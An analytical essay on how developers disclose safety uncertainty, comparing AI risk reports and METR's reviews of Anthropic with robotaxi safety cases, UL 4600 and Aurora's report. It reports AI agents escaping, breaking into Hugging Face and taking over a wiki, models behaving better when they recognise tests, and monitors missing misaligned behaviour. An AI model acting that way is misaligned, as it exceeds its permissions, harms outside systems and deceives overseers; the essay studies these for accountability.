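Risk reports are the newest kind of disclosure. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first attempt, covered models it had already released by summer 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is much more ambitious. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post for security specialists.

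### Three developers compared

The table compares Anthropic's August 2026 report with the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted in 2025 and the cards they published that year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for release | Levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, with the remaining risk rated in words such as "low" | "High" ability requires safeguards before release, and "critical" ability requires them during development too | "Critical capability levels", with warning levels set below them |
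| Confidence or error ranges | Mainly words, such as "somewhat unlikely" | Ranges for some test scores | Mainly plain scores, such as the number of tasks completed |
| Tests not done | A list of ways the assessment could be wrong | A warning that more testing could reveal greater abilities | Notes that a model is close enough to a level to need more testing |
| Timing | System card at release, risk report about every six months | Usually at release, but about three weeks later for its "deep research" tool | Usually at release, but about three weeks later for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

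Readers can learn from these thresholds when a company will take extra care, but not how much harm it is willing to accept. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Widen's objection to Aurora's "sufficiently safe" applies here too, because a reader can't tell how much risk would remain.

The companies have been more open when they couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. Both companies released their models with stronger safeguards. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini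 2.5 Deep Think had reached a warning level for similar dangers. Each company disclosed its doubt before anyone had proved a hazard, and hardly any disclosure laws would have required it to do so.

One weakness of risk reports is that they can appear after a model is in use. Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's August report, was already in use in June, when the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using it. The full argument for its safety did not appear until about two months later.

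METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, nevertheless thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It can do so while only the company's own staff are using it, so a report at release may also come too late. But a customer deciding whether to adopt a new model needs the information by release day, and a report every six months usually won't provide it by then.

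A late report can also rest on evidence that nobody had at release. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as "very low". Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of evidence that appeared after release, including its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field.

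Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but it had not shown this when it released the model. Some of the evidence that the model was safe enough to use came from the public's use of it, which is a drawback of learning from release.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

The August report's longest argument concerns the risk that a misaligned model will contribute to a catastrophe. In February Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old one. Its main claims were roughly these:

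1. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment Anthropic already knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts could also have escaped notice, but should cause little harm.
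5. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or limited to certain contexts. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the hidden, pervasive kind.

Anthropic also disclosed uncertainty about safety by listing which of its assumptions could be wrong. The models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, or might change suddenly as models get larger. Models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and so behave better in them than in ordinary use. Some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

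It is harder to work out how much doubt Anthropic has, because words such as "very unlikely" can, on their own, mean quite different things to different readers. One reader might take hidden, pervasive misalignment to have a 1% chance, and the safeguards to have a 30% chance of failing against it, which gives a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe. Another might take the same words to mean 10% and 45%, which gives 4.5%, 15 times as high. Accounting for the models' limited abilities would lower both figures.

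Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety claims across the AI industry are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks auditing those claims would not be enough, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence.

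### METR's October review

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. A company that relies on its models' limits loses that protection as the models improve, so it has less reason for confidence when releasing a more capable model than a company whose safeguards work.

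The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose, for example, that a company's methods produce a verdict of "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk really is low, and 60% of the time when it isn't. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before reading the report should be only 60% confident afterwards that the risk is low. Readers would learn very little from such a verdict, even if the company reached it honestly.

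After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring is one of the safeguards in Anthropic's argument, so people who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in that part of the argument. Anthropic may have had good reasons to omit the examples, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But it could still have told readers that the missing examples were unfavourable.

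Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's feedback and say that none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators than this review had.

METR's review is one group's judgement, based on one document, and seeing Anthropic's raw data might have made METR more or less worried. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its criticism.

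### What the public version left out

METR had much better access for its next project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

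The public and private versions of the August report also differed in how they described the speed-up from AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called the speed-up significant but less than twofold in the public version. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

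The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, so it was not a lie by the traditional definition. But it disclosed only which side of a boundary Anthropic was on, not how close it was to the other side, so readers could reasonably have inferred that the company was more certain than it was.

METR reported its own doubts in more detail. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's main index of ability, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Progress has probably accelerated, but these figures don't establish by how much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from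 the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a better reason than embarrassment, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know that evidence is missing and who has seen it, which is more than they could learn from Tesla's redacted crash reports.

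Redactions were lighter in a trial assessment earlier in the year, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. But that assessment covered the danger from AI agents inside the companies, and evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models is probably more useful to competitors.

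Cotra adds that if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, without its evidence, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and companies can choose lenient evaluators. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and METR itself did not publish the prompts it used in an investigation of OpenAI.

### The British testing dispute

Outside evaluators also need developers to give them access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, had tested leading developers' models before release under voluntary arrangements. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to the institute, which had never before been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that similar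 American organisations did get access.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some in Britain feared only the US government would review the most advanced models. The institute's work had recently proved useful, since its tests of Mythos 5 had led it to report an incident in August.

Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to include more partners, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible". Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) described reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been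 the policy for every new frontier model. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

If Anthropic was following that policy when it launched Mythos 5.1, the decision is weak evidence of whether the company was willing to be tested. It is unclear from these accounts whether it would have shared the model if nobody had objected. Either way, the institute could not look for faults that American testers might have missed.

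The governments settled the matter within weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that on 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access. Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the company or its government can end it at any time.

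### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the three had done.

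The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

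Both accounts could be partly true. A company that invites an evaluator in can still have legitimate rules about what employees pass on, and an employee can break those rules while trying to make the investigation more accurate. Outsiders can't decide between the accounts without knowing what information was involved, and OpenAI may be unable to publish that information if it is sensitive. Someone independent of both sides could examine it privately and publish a conclusion.

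The dismissals could discourage disclosure even if OpenAI was right about the rules. The researchers said they feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. An engineer who isn't sure what three colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

### When the public heard about the 2026 incidents

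In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute disclosed several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on outside systems. The delays before disclosure had different causes.

Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth, which happened in January and became public on 9 September. Anthropic took at least six months to notice it, finding it in August, and then less than six weeks to disclose it. A rule requiring prompt reports of known incidents would therefore have done little to shorten the total delay. Anthropic found it while collecting records to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside review did more to reveal it than any reporting deadline would have.

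The same problem affected one of the ratings in the August report. Anthropic disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that it hadn't noticed at the time. It then revised its earlier risk assessment for the worse. A company can report everything it knows and still give readers too favourable a picture if it hasn't checked whether its safeguards are working.

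Some of OpenAI's delay in disclosing incidents may have come after it discovered them. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), prominent critics of the industry, date the first escapes to May and the attacks on other companies to July in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, but they complain that METR's investigation in August revealed something much worse than the first announcements had implied. In a separate incident, agents took over an old German-language wiki. They were active there in late May, but this became public only in early September. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, says OpenAI seems to have known about it long before then. If so, a deadline for reporting known incidents would have helped.

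The British institute reported its incident on 4 August, and Yudkowsky and colleagues date the events to July. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October. The public therefore heard about the incident within weeks and got the developer's explanation more than two months later, which seems a reasonable order.

### Anthropic's share offering

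On 26 October 2026, six days after METR's review, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. A company has stronger legal reasons to be careful in such a filing than in a voluntary report, because investors can sue over what the filing leaves out, as the *Omnicare* ruling shows. If Anthropic told investors that its models' risk was low, it would have to consider whether they also needed to know that METR had found the supporting evidence weak.

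The filing, as *Fortune* described it that month, gives investors some information about who will settle such questions. A trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders who thought Anthropic was taking too much risk could sell their shares, but they would have little power to change its decisions by voting.

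That is more than a risk report would normally tell investors about control, but it doesn't show how likely the models are to do harm. Securities law focuses on what a failure would cost investors, so a filing can comply by warning of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Investors who want to judge the safety doubts are likely to learn more from the August report, read together with METR's reviews.

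### The developers' defence

Developers can fairly say that they publish more than the law requires. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic published 186 pages and then let METR criticise them publicly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. These include a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and an episode in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

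Developers can also argue that candour puts them at a disadvantage. METR could catch the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had provided the survey, and critics can quote Anthropic's own list of limitations against it. Critics have much less to quote from a rival that publishes a page of test scores.

Developers that don't publish safety tests do attract some criticism. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic objected, and xAI published a model card the next month. But without results to examine, the researchers could object only that the tests were missing. Criticism of the results themselves is more likely to worry a customer or a regulator.

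This defence is a good reason to judge companies by how they respond to the problems they find rather than by how many they admit to. It is less convincing as an excuse for what Anthropic left out, because the company had already written that its research speed-up might exceed a factor of two, and publishing that sentence would have revealed very little to a competitor.

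## What should a disclosure of safety uncertainty contain?

A short disclosure can be useful if it covers seven things. Even hundreds of pages about safety can leave out what a cyclist or a regulator most needs to know. The table shows how a robotaxi company about to start service in Denver might describe each of the seven badly and well.

| Subject | Unhelpful | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for release | "We will launch when we are ready." | "We will remove the safety driver when we are 95% confident that our cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets." |
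| Evidence and its error range | "We have tested for millions of miles." | "We drove 4 million miles with safety drivers. Our simulations suggest that without them we would have had 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.3." |
| Conditions covered | "Our cars handle everyday driving." | "The evidence covers dry and wet roads in central Denver with speed limits up to 45 mph." |
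| Tests not done | "No technology is perfect." | "We have not tested the cars in snow or in a citywide power cut." |
| People most exposed | "We care about every road user." | "Our cars notice wheelchair users later than other pedestrians, and we have only 300 recordings of them." |
| What would stop the release | "We monitor safety constantly." | "We will suspend the service if we have six injury crashes in the first 3 million miles." |
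| Independent checks | "Leading experts have reviewed our work." | "An engineering firm that we paid checked our injury estimate. It did not examine our software." |

A developer can say who is most exposed before it has proof. Koopman and Widen suggest looking at groups such as road workers, children, cyclists, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. If the developer has little data on one of these groups, it can say so.

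Risk can also depend on where people live. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. The district's residents would learn very little about their own risk from a citywide figure.

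### Koopman's conditions for deployment

Koopman thinks that who decides when to deploy, and on what evidence, is the most important ethical issue in automated driving. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, lists five things that the decision should involve:

- a public prediction of how safe the vehicles will be
- the concerns of the people affected
- openness about data and procedures
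- accountability for any losses
- a service that does not discriminate.

The prediction is a useful addition to the seven subjects in the table because events can prove it wrong. If a company predicts 1.5 injury crashes per million miles and then has 4, people know to trust its next prediction less.

But a company can't meet all of Koopman's conditions by publishing a document. Even an excellent disclosure doesn't give residents a say in the decision or cover an injured cyclist's hospital bill.

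According to notes on the discussion after his talk, Koopman arrives at a safety margin of 100 by allowing a factor of 10 for uncertainty about the vehicles' performance and another factor of 10 for the way they redistribute risk. That margin is very demanding, since Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is only a factor of about 20. Koopman would let a company choose a smaller margin if it did the work to justify it, and a disclosure is the natural place for that justification.

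### How a safety case works

A safety case is the longer argument behind a short disclosure. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a common way of setting one out, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The Denver company could use it like this:

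1. **Claim.** The cars are acceptably safe to carry passengers in central Denver without a safety driver, except in snow.
2. **Argument.** This is true if the cars drive safely when everything works, respond safely when something breaks, and get off the road before snow settles. Each of these becomes a smaller claim that needs its own support.
3. **Evidence.** To support the claim about snow, the company reports that its cars parked in time in 1,990 of 2,000 simulated snowstorms.
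4. **Recorded doubts.** The simulations assumed that weather warnings arrive at least 20 minutes ahead. If a warning comes late, the evidence no longer supports the claim.

Engineers call a doubt like the one about late warnings a "defeater". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) looks for defeaters by arguing against each claim and writing down the gaps. The company can then run more tests, narrow its claim or admit that the doubt remains. Without the fourth step, a safety case can become a collection of reasons to go ahead.

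Some doubts will remain even after extensive testing. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with 100 million miles of road data, 10 million miles of road tests and 10 billion miles of simulation based on the data. If 50 kinds of dangerous event each happen once every 100 million miles on average, about 18 of them will be missing from the road data by chance, so the developer may never simulate them. Together, those 18 will happen about once every 5.5 million miles. If one in ten of these events kills somebody, they alone will cause about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the rate for human drivers.

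### What UL 4600 requires

In April 2020, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, published the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, known as UL 4600, which covers the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Koopman was its main technical contributor. The standard requires a company to support its claims with argument and evidence and to keep a log of hazards, but the company may use any reasonable method to find them. The safety case must cover everything that safety depends on, including maintenance and remote support. The third edition added trucks, as described in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

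The standard lists many things to consider, and UL expects companies to add their own. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Companies must also track safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal a mistake in the safety case after release. For example, if the Denver cars begin braking hard twice as often, the company should find out why before anyone is hurt.

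UL 4600 defines a vehicle as safe if the remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", which the company writes. The standard doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so in principle a company could accept twice the death rate of human drivers and still satisfy the definition, as long as it argued its case well.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard also doesn't require a company to show technical information from its safety case to the public or any third party. The assessment report states how far the company has met the requirements without revealing the safety case's contents. An independent assessor has to check the work, but Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the assessor may be a company employee. A company's claim to conform to UL 4600 is therefore good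 evidence that it has thought about safety in an organised way, but outsiders still won't know what risk it has accepted.

### Aurora's 2025 safety report

The safety report that Aurora published shortly before its first driverless truck runs is a good test of what a serious company discloses voluntarily. The 75-page report is strongest on operating conditions. Aurora names its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, and says its trucks can handle sustained winds of 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph at launch. It also says that it hasn't designed the trucks for icy roads and will keep them off the road when there is ice.

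Aurora is less clear about rain. It lists light to medium rain among the conditions for 2025, but says in a later passage that it plans to add driverless operation in bad weather during the year. Someone driving to Houston would have to compare the two passages to work out that a truck with nobody aboard probably wouldn't run in the rain at launch.

Aurora says much less about its standard for release. It promises to establish "an acceptable level of performance" before any driverless launch and to complete its safety case, but gives no number. A Safety Review Board of senior managers makes the decision. If the trucks fail a safety requirement in testing, the board can accept the risk, but Aurora doesn't list any risks it has accepted. The release process also takes business and legal risks into account. Employees can report dangers without punishment and ask for the fleet to be grounded.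 This offers some protection against commercial pressure, but readers can't tell how the board would weigh a safety doubt against a missed launch date.

Aurora's most striking evidence comes from simulations of fatal crashes involving human-driven trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. Aurora found that its software would have prevented all 29 crashes started by a vehicle it could have been driving. Even if those 29 were a random sample of future dangers, a system that failed in 10% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of preventing them all. Aurora doesn't report results for crashes that someone else started, its total mileage on public roads, its crash rate or any error ranges.

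Aurora paid TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, to audit its safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling risks. After a two-month audit, TÜV SÜD gave a very favourable verdict, but it didn't test how well the trucks drive. Aurora lists UL 4600 among the standards that apply to self-driving technology but doesn't claim to conform to it.

The template is part of the problem. Aurora organised its report around 12 subjects that NHTSA suggests, such as data recording and crash protection, and the company's threshold for release isn't one of them. But companies can go further, as Waymo (2025) did when it published an overview of the criteria it uses to judge, before deployment, whether its system is ready.

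### "No fatalities in 50 million miles"

A good safety record can be luck. Koopman notes that if the start-up in *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* gets through its December demonstration without hurting anyone, people can call the demonstration safe on the principle of "no harm/no foul". At the start-up's own odds, five out of six equally reckless companies could make the same claim.

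Larger numbers can mislead in the same way. If a fleet has driven 50 million miles without a death, its developer can truthfully report "no fatalities". But by the formula for failure-free miles used earlier, the 95% upper bound on the fleet's death rate is about 3 divided by 50 million, or 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 5.5 times the human rate of 1.09.

The upper bound is the highest death rate that the record doesn't rule out at this level of confidence. A fleet with that rate would have only a 5% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death. The chance would be 58% for a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers and 34% for one twice as deadly.

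| Misleading | Adequate |
|---|---|
| "Our cars have driven 50 million miles with no fatalities." | "Nobody has died in a crash involving our cars in 50 million miles. Human drivers cause about one death every 92 million miles, so we do not yet know whether our cars are more or less deadly. Their true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 5.5 times the human rate. Nearly all these miles were on city streets in good weather." |

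Announcing only that the cars "may be 5.5 times as deadly as human drivers" would also be misleading, since the record fits a very safe fleet even better. If the company has good injury data, it should publish that as well.

Even the adequate statement leaves out software updates. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any update could make the older miles irrelevant. If only the last 10 million miles used the current software and the company counted only those, the upper bound would rise to 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Ignoring the older miles completely is too strict if the update was small, but the company should say how many miles the current version has driven.

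### Who should receive what

A company can give different people different amounts of detail, since a pedestrian doesn't want the whole safety case and a criminal shouldn't have the parts that explain how to defeat the brakes.

| Who receives it | What they receive | When the company updates it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A page or two on the seven subjects, regular figures for mileage, injuries and deaths, and a note of what the company has withheld and who has seen it | Before release, then every month, and immediately if there is a new danger that people can avoid |
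| Regulators | The full safety case, including unresolved doubts, accepted risks and near misses | Before release, before a move to a new area or a major software change, and within days of a serious surprise |
| Outside evaluators, under confidentiality | Raw data, test results, access to the system and interviews with staff, with the right to publish their conclusions | Whenever the evidence for an important claim changes |

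The short public version has to give the same impression as the long one. An outside evaluator can check this by asking whether someone who had read everything would be noticeably more worried than someone who had read only the public version. If so, the company should rewrite the public version, even if every sentence in it is true. METR was able to make this kind of comparison for Anthropic's risk report because it had read the internal version.

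A company that changes its software every week can't repeat a full review each time, but it can check which claims in its safety case each change affects. For example, new colours on the passenger screen affect hardly any claims, while a new way of detecting pedestrians affects many.

Developers should also update the disclosure after near misses. Koopman and Wagner argue that a developer releasing a car with so much uncertainty must investigate every incident and can't wait for a pattern of fatal crashes. If cars nearly hit cyclists 100 times for every time they hit one, a company that counts near misses can spot a bad software update much earlier.

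### How disclosure fails

People stop reading when there are too many warnings. Suppose a notice contains 60 warnings in no particular order, and one is that a company's self-driving cars may not detect road workers at dusk. A site manager who reads five at random has a 1 in 12 chance of finding it. The company should put the most important warnings first, leave out immaterial ones, and send the warning about road workers directly to firms that repair roads.

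Standardised wording can make a warning useless. "Performance may vary in adverse conditions" is true of every car, so nobody can use it to choose between two companies or decide whether to travel. A simple check is whether a competitor could publish the same sentence unchanged. Standardised figures are more useful, because people can compare companies that all count injury crashes in the same way.

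Disclosure also fails when nobody can act on it. SAE Update (2023) quoted Koopman as saying that the United States had "no credible regulatory oversight" of automated vehicle safety before deployment. In a March 2023 talk, he said that NHTSA's December 2020 proposal to require safety cases had stalled. California can withdraw a company's permit, as it did with Cruise, but in a place without such powers, a company could disclose a serious doubt about safety and deploy its vehicles anyway.

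A warning can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. If a company tells road workers that its cars may not detect them at dusk and then keeps running the cars at dusk, the workers have to stop work early or accept the danger. The company might later argue that the workers knew the risk. It would be fairer to keep the cars away from roadworks until they can detect the workers.

### Why disclosure isn't enough

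Suppose a company publishes excellent evidence that its cars kill twice as many people per mile as human drivers, and releases them anyway because it expects them to improve. Passengers can refuse to ride, but publishing the evidence doesn't make a child crossing the road any safer. At his talk, Koopman said that wanting automated vehicles to arrive sooner could not justify putting other people on the road in more danger. Porter and colleagues would call a system ethically acceptable only if nobody it affects could reasonably object to its use. The child's parents could reasonably object, and they could cite the company's own disclosure as evidence.

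Koopman and Wagner accept that a company may have to release a car before it can be confident that the car is safe enough. But they require enough evidence to reasonably expect that the car will be acceptably safe, along with rigorous engineering, close monitoring after release and a strong safety culture. They reject the argument that the standard can be low at the start because later updates will fix the faults.

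Two companies could be equally candid about the safety of their self-driving cars. One expects its cars to be 50% safer than human drivers, though they could be anywhere from 80% safer to 20% more dangerous. The other expects its cars to be 20% more dangerous at first and hopes to fix them later. On Koopman and Wagner's approach, the first company might be justified in starting with a small fleet that it is ready to stop, but the second should keep its safety drivers, however honestly it describes the risk.
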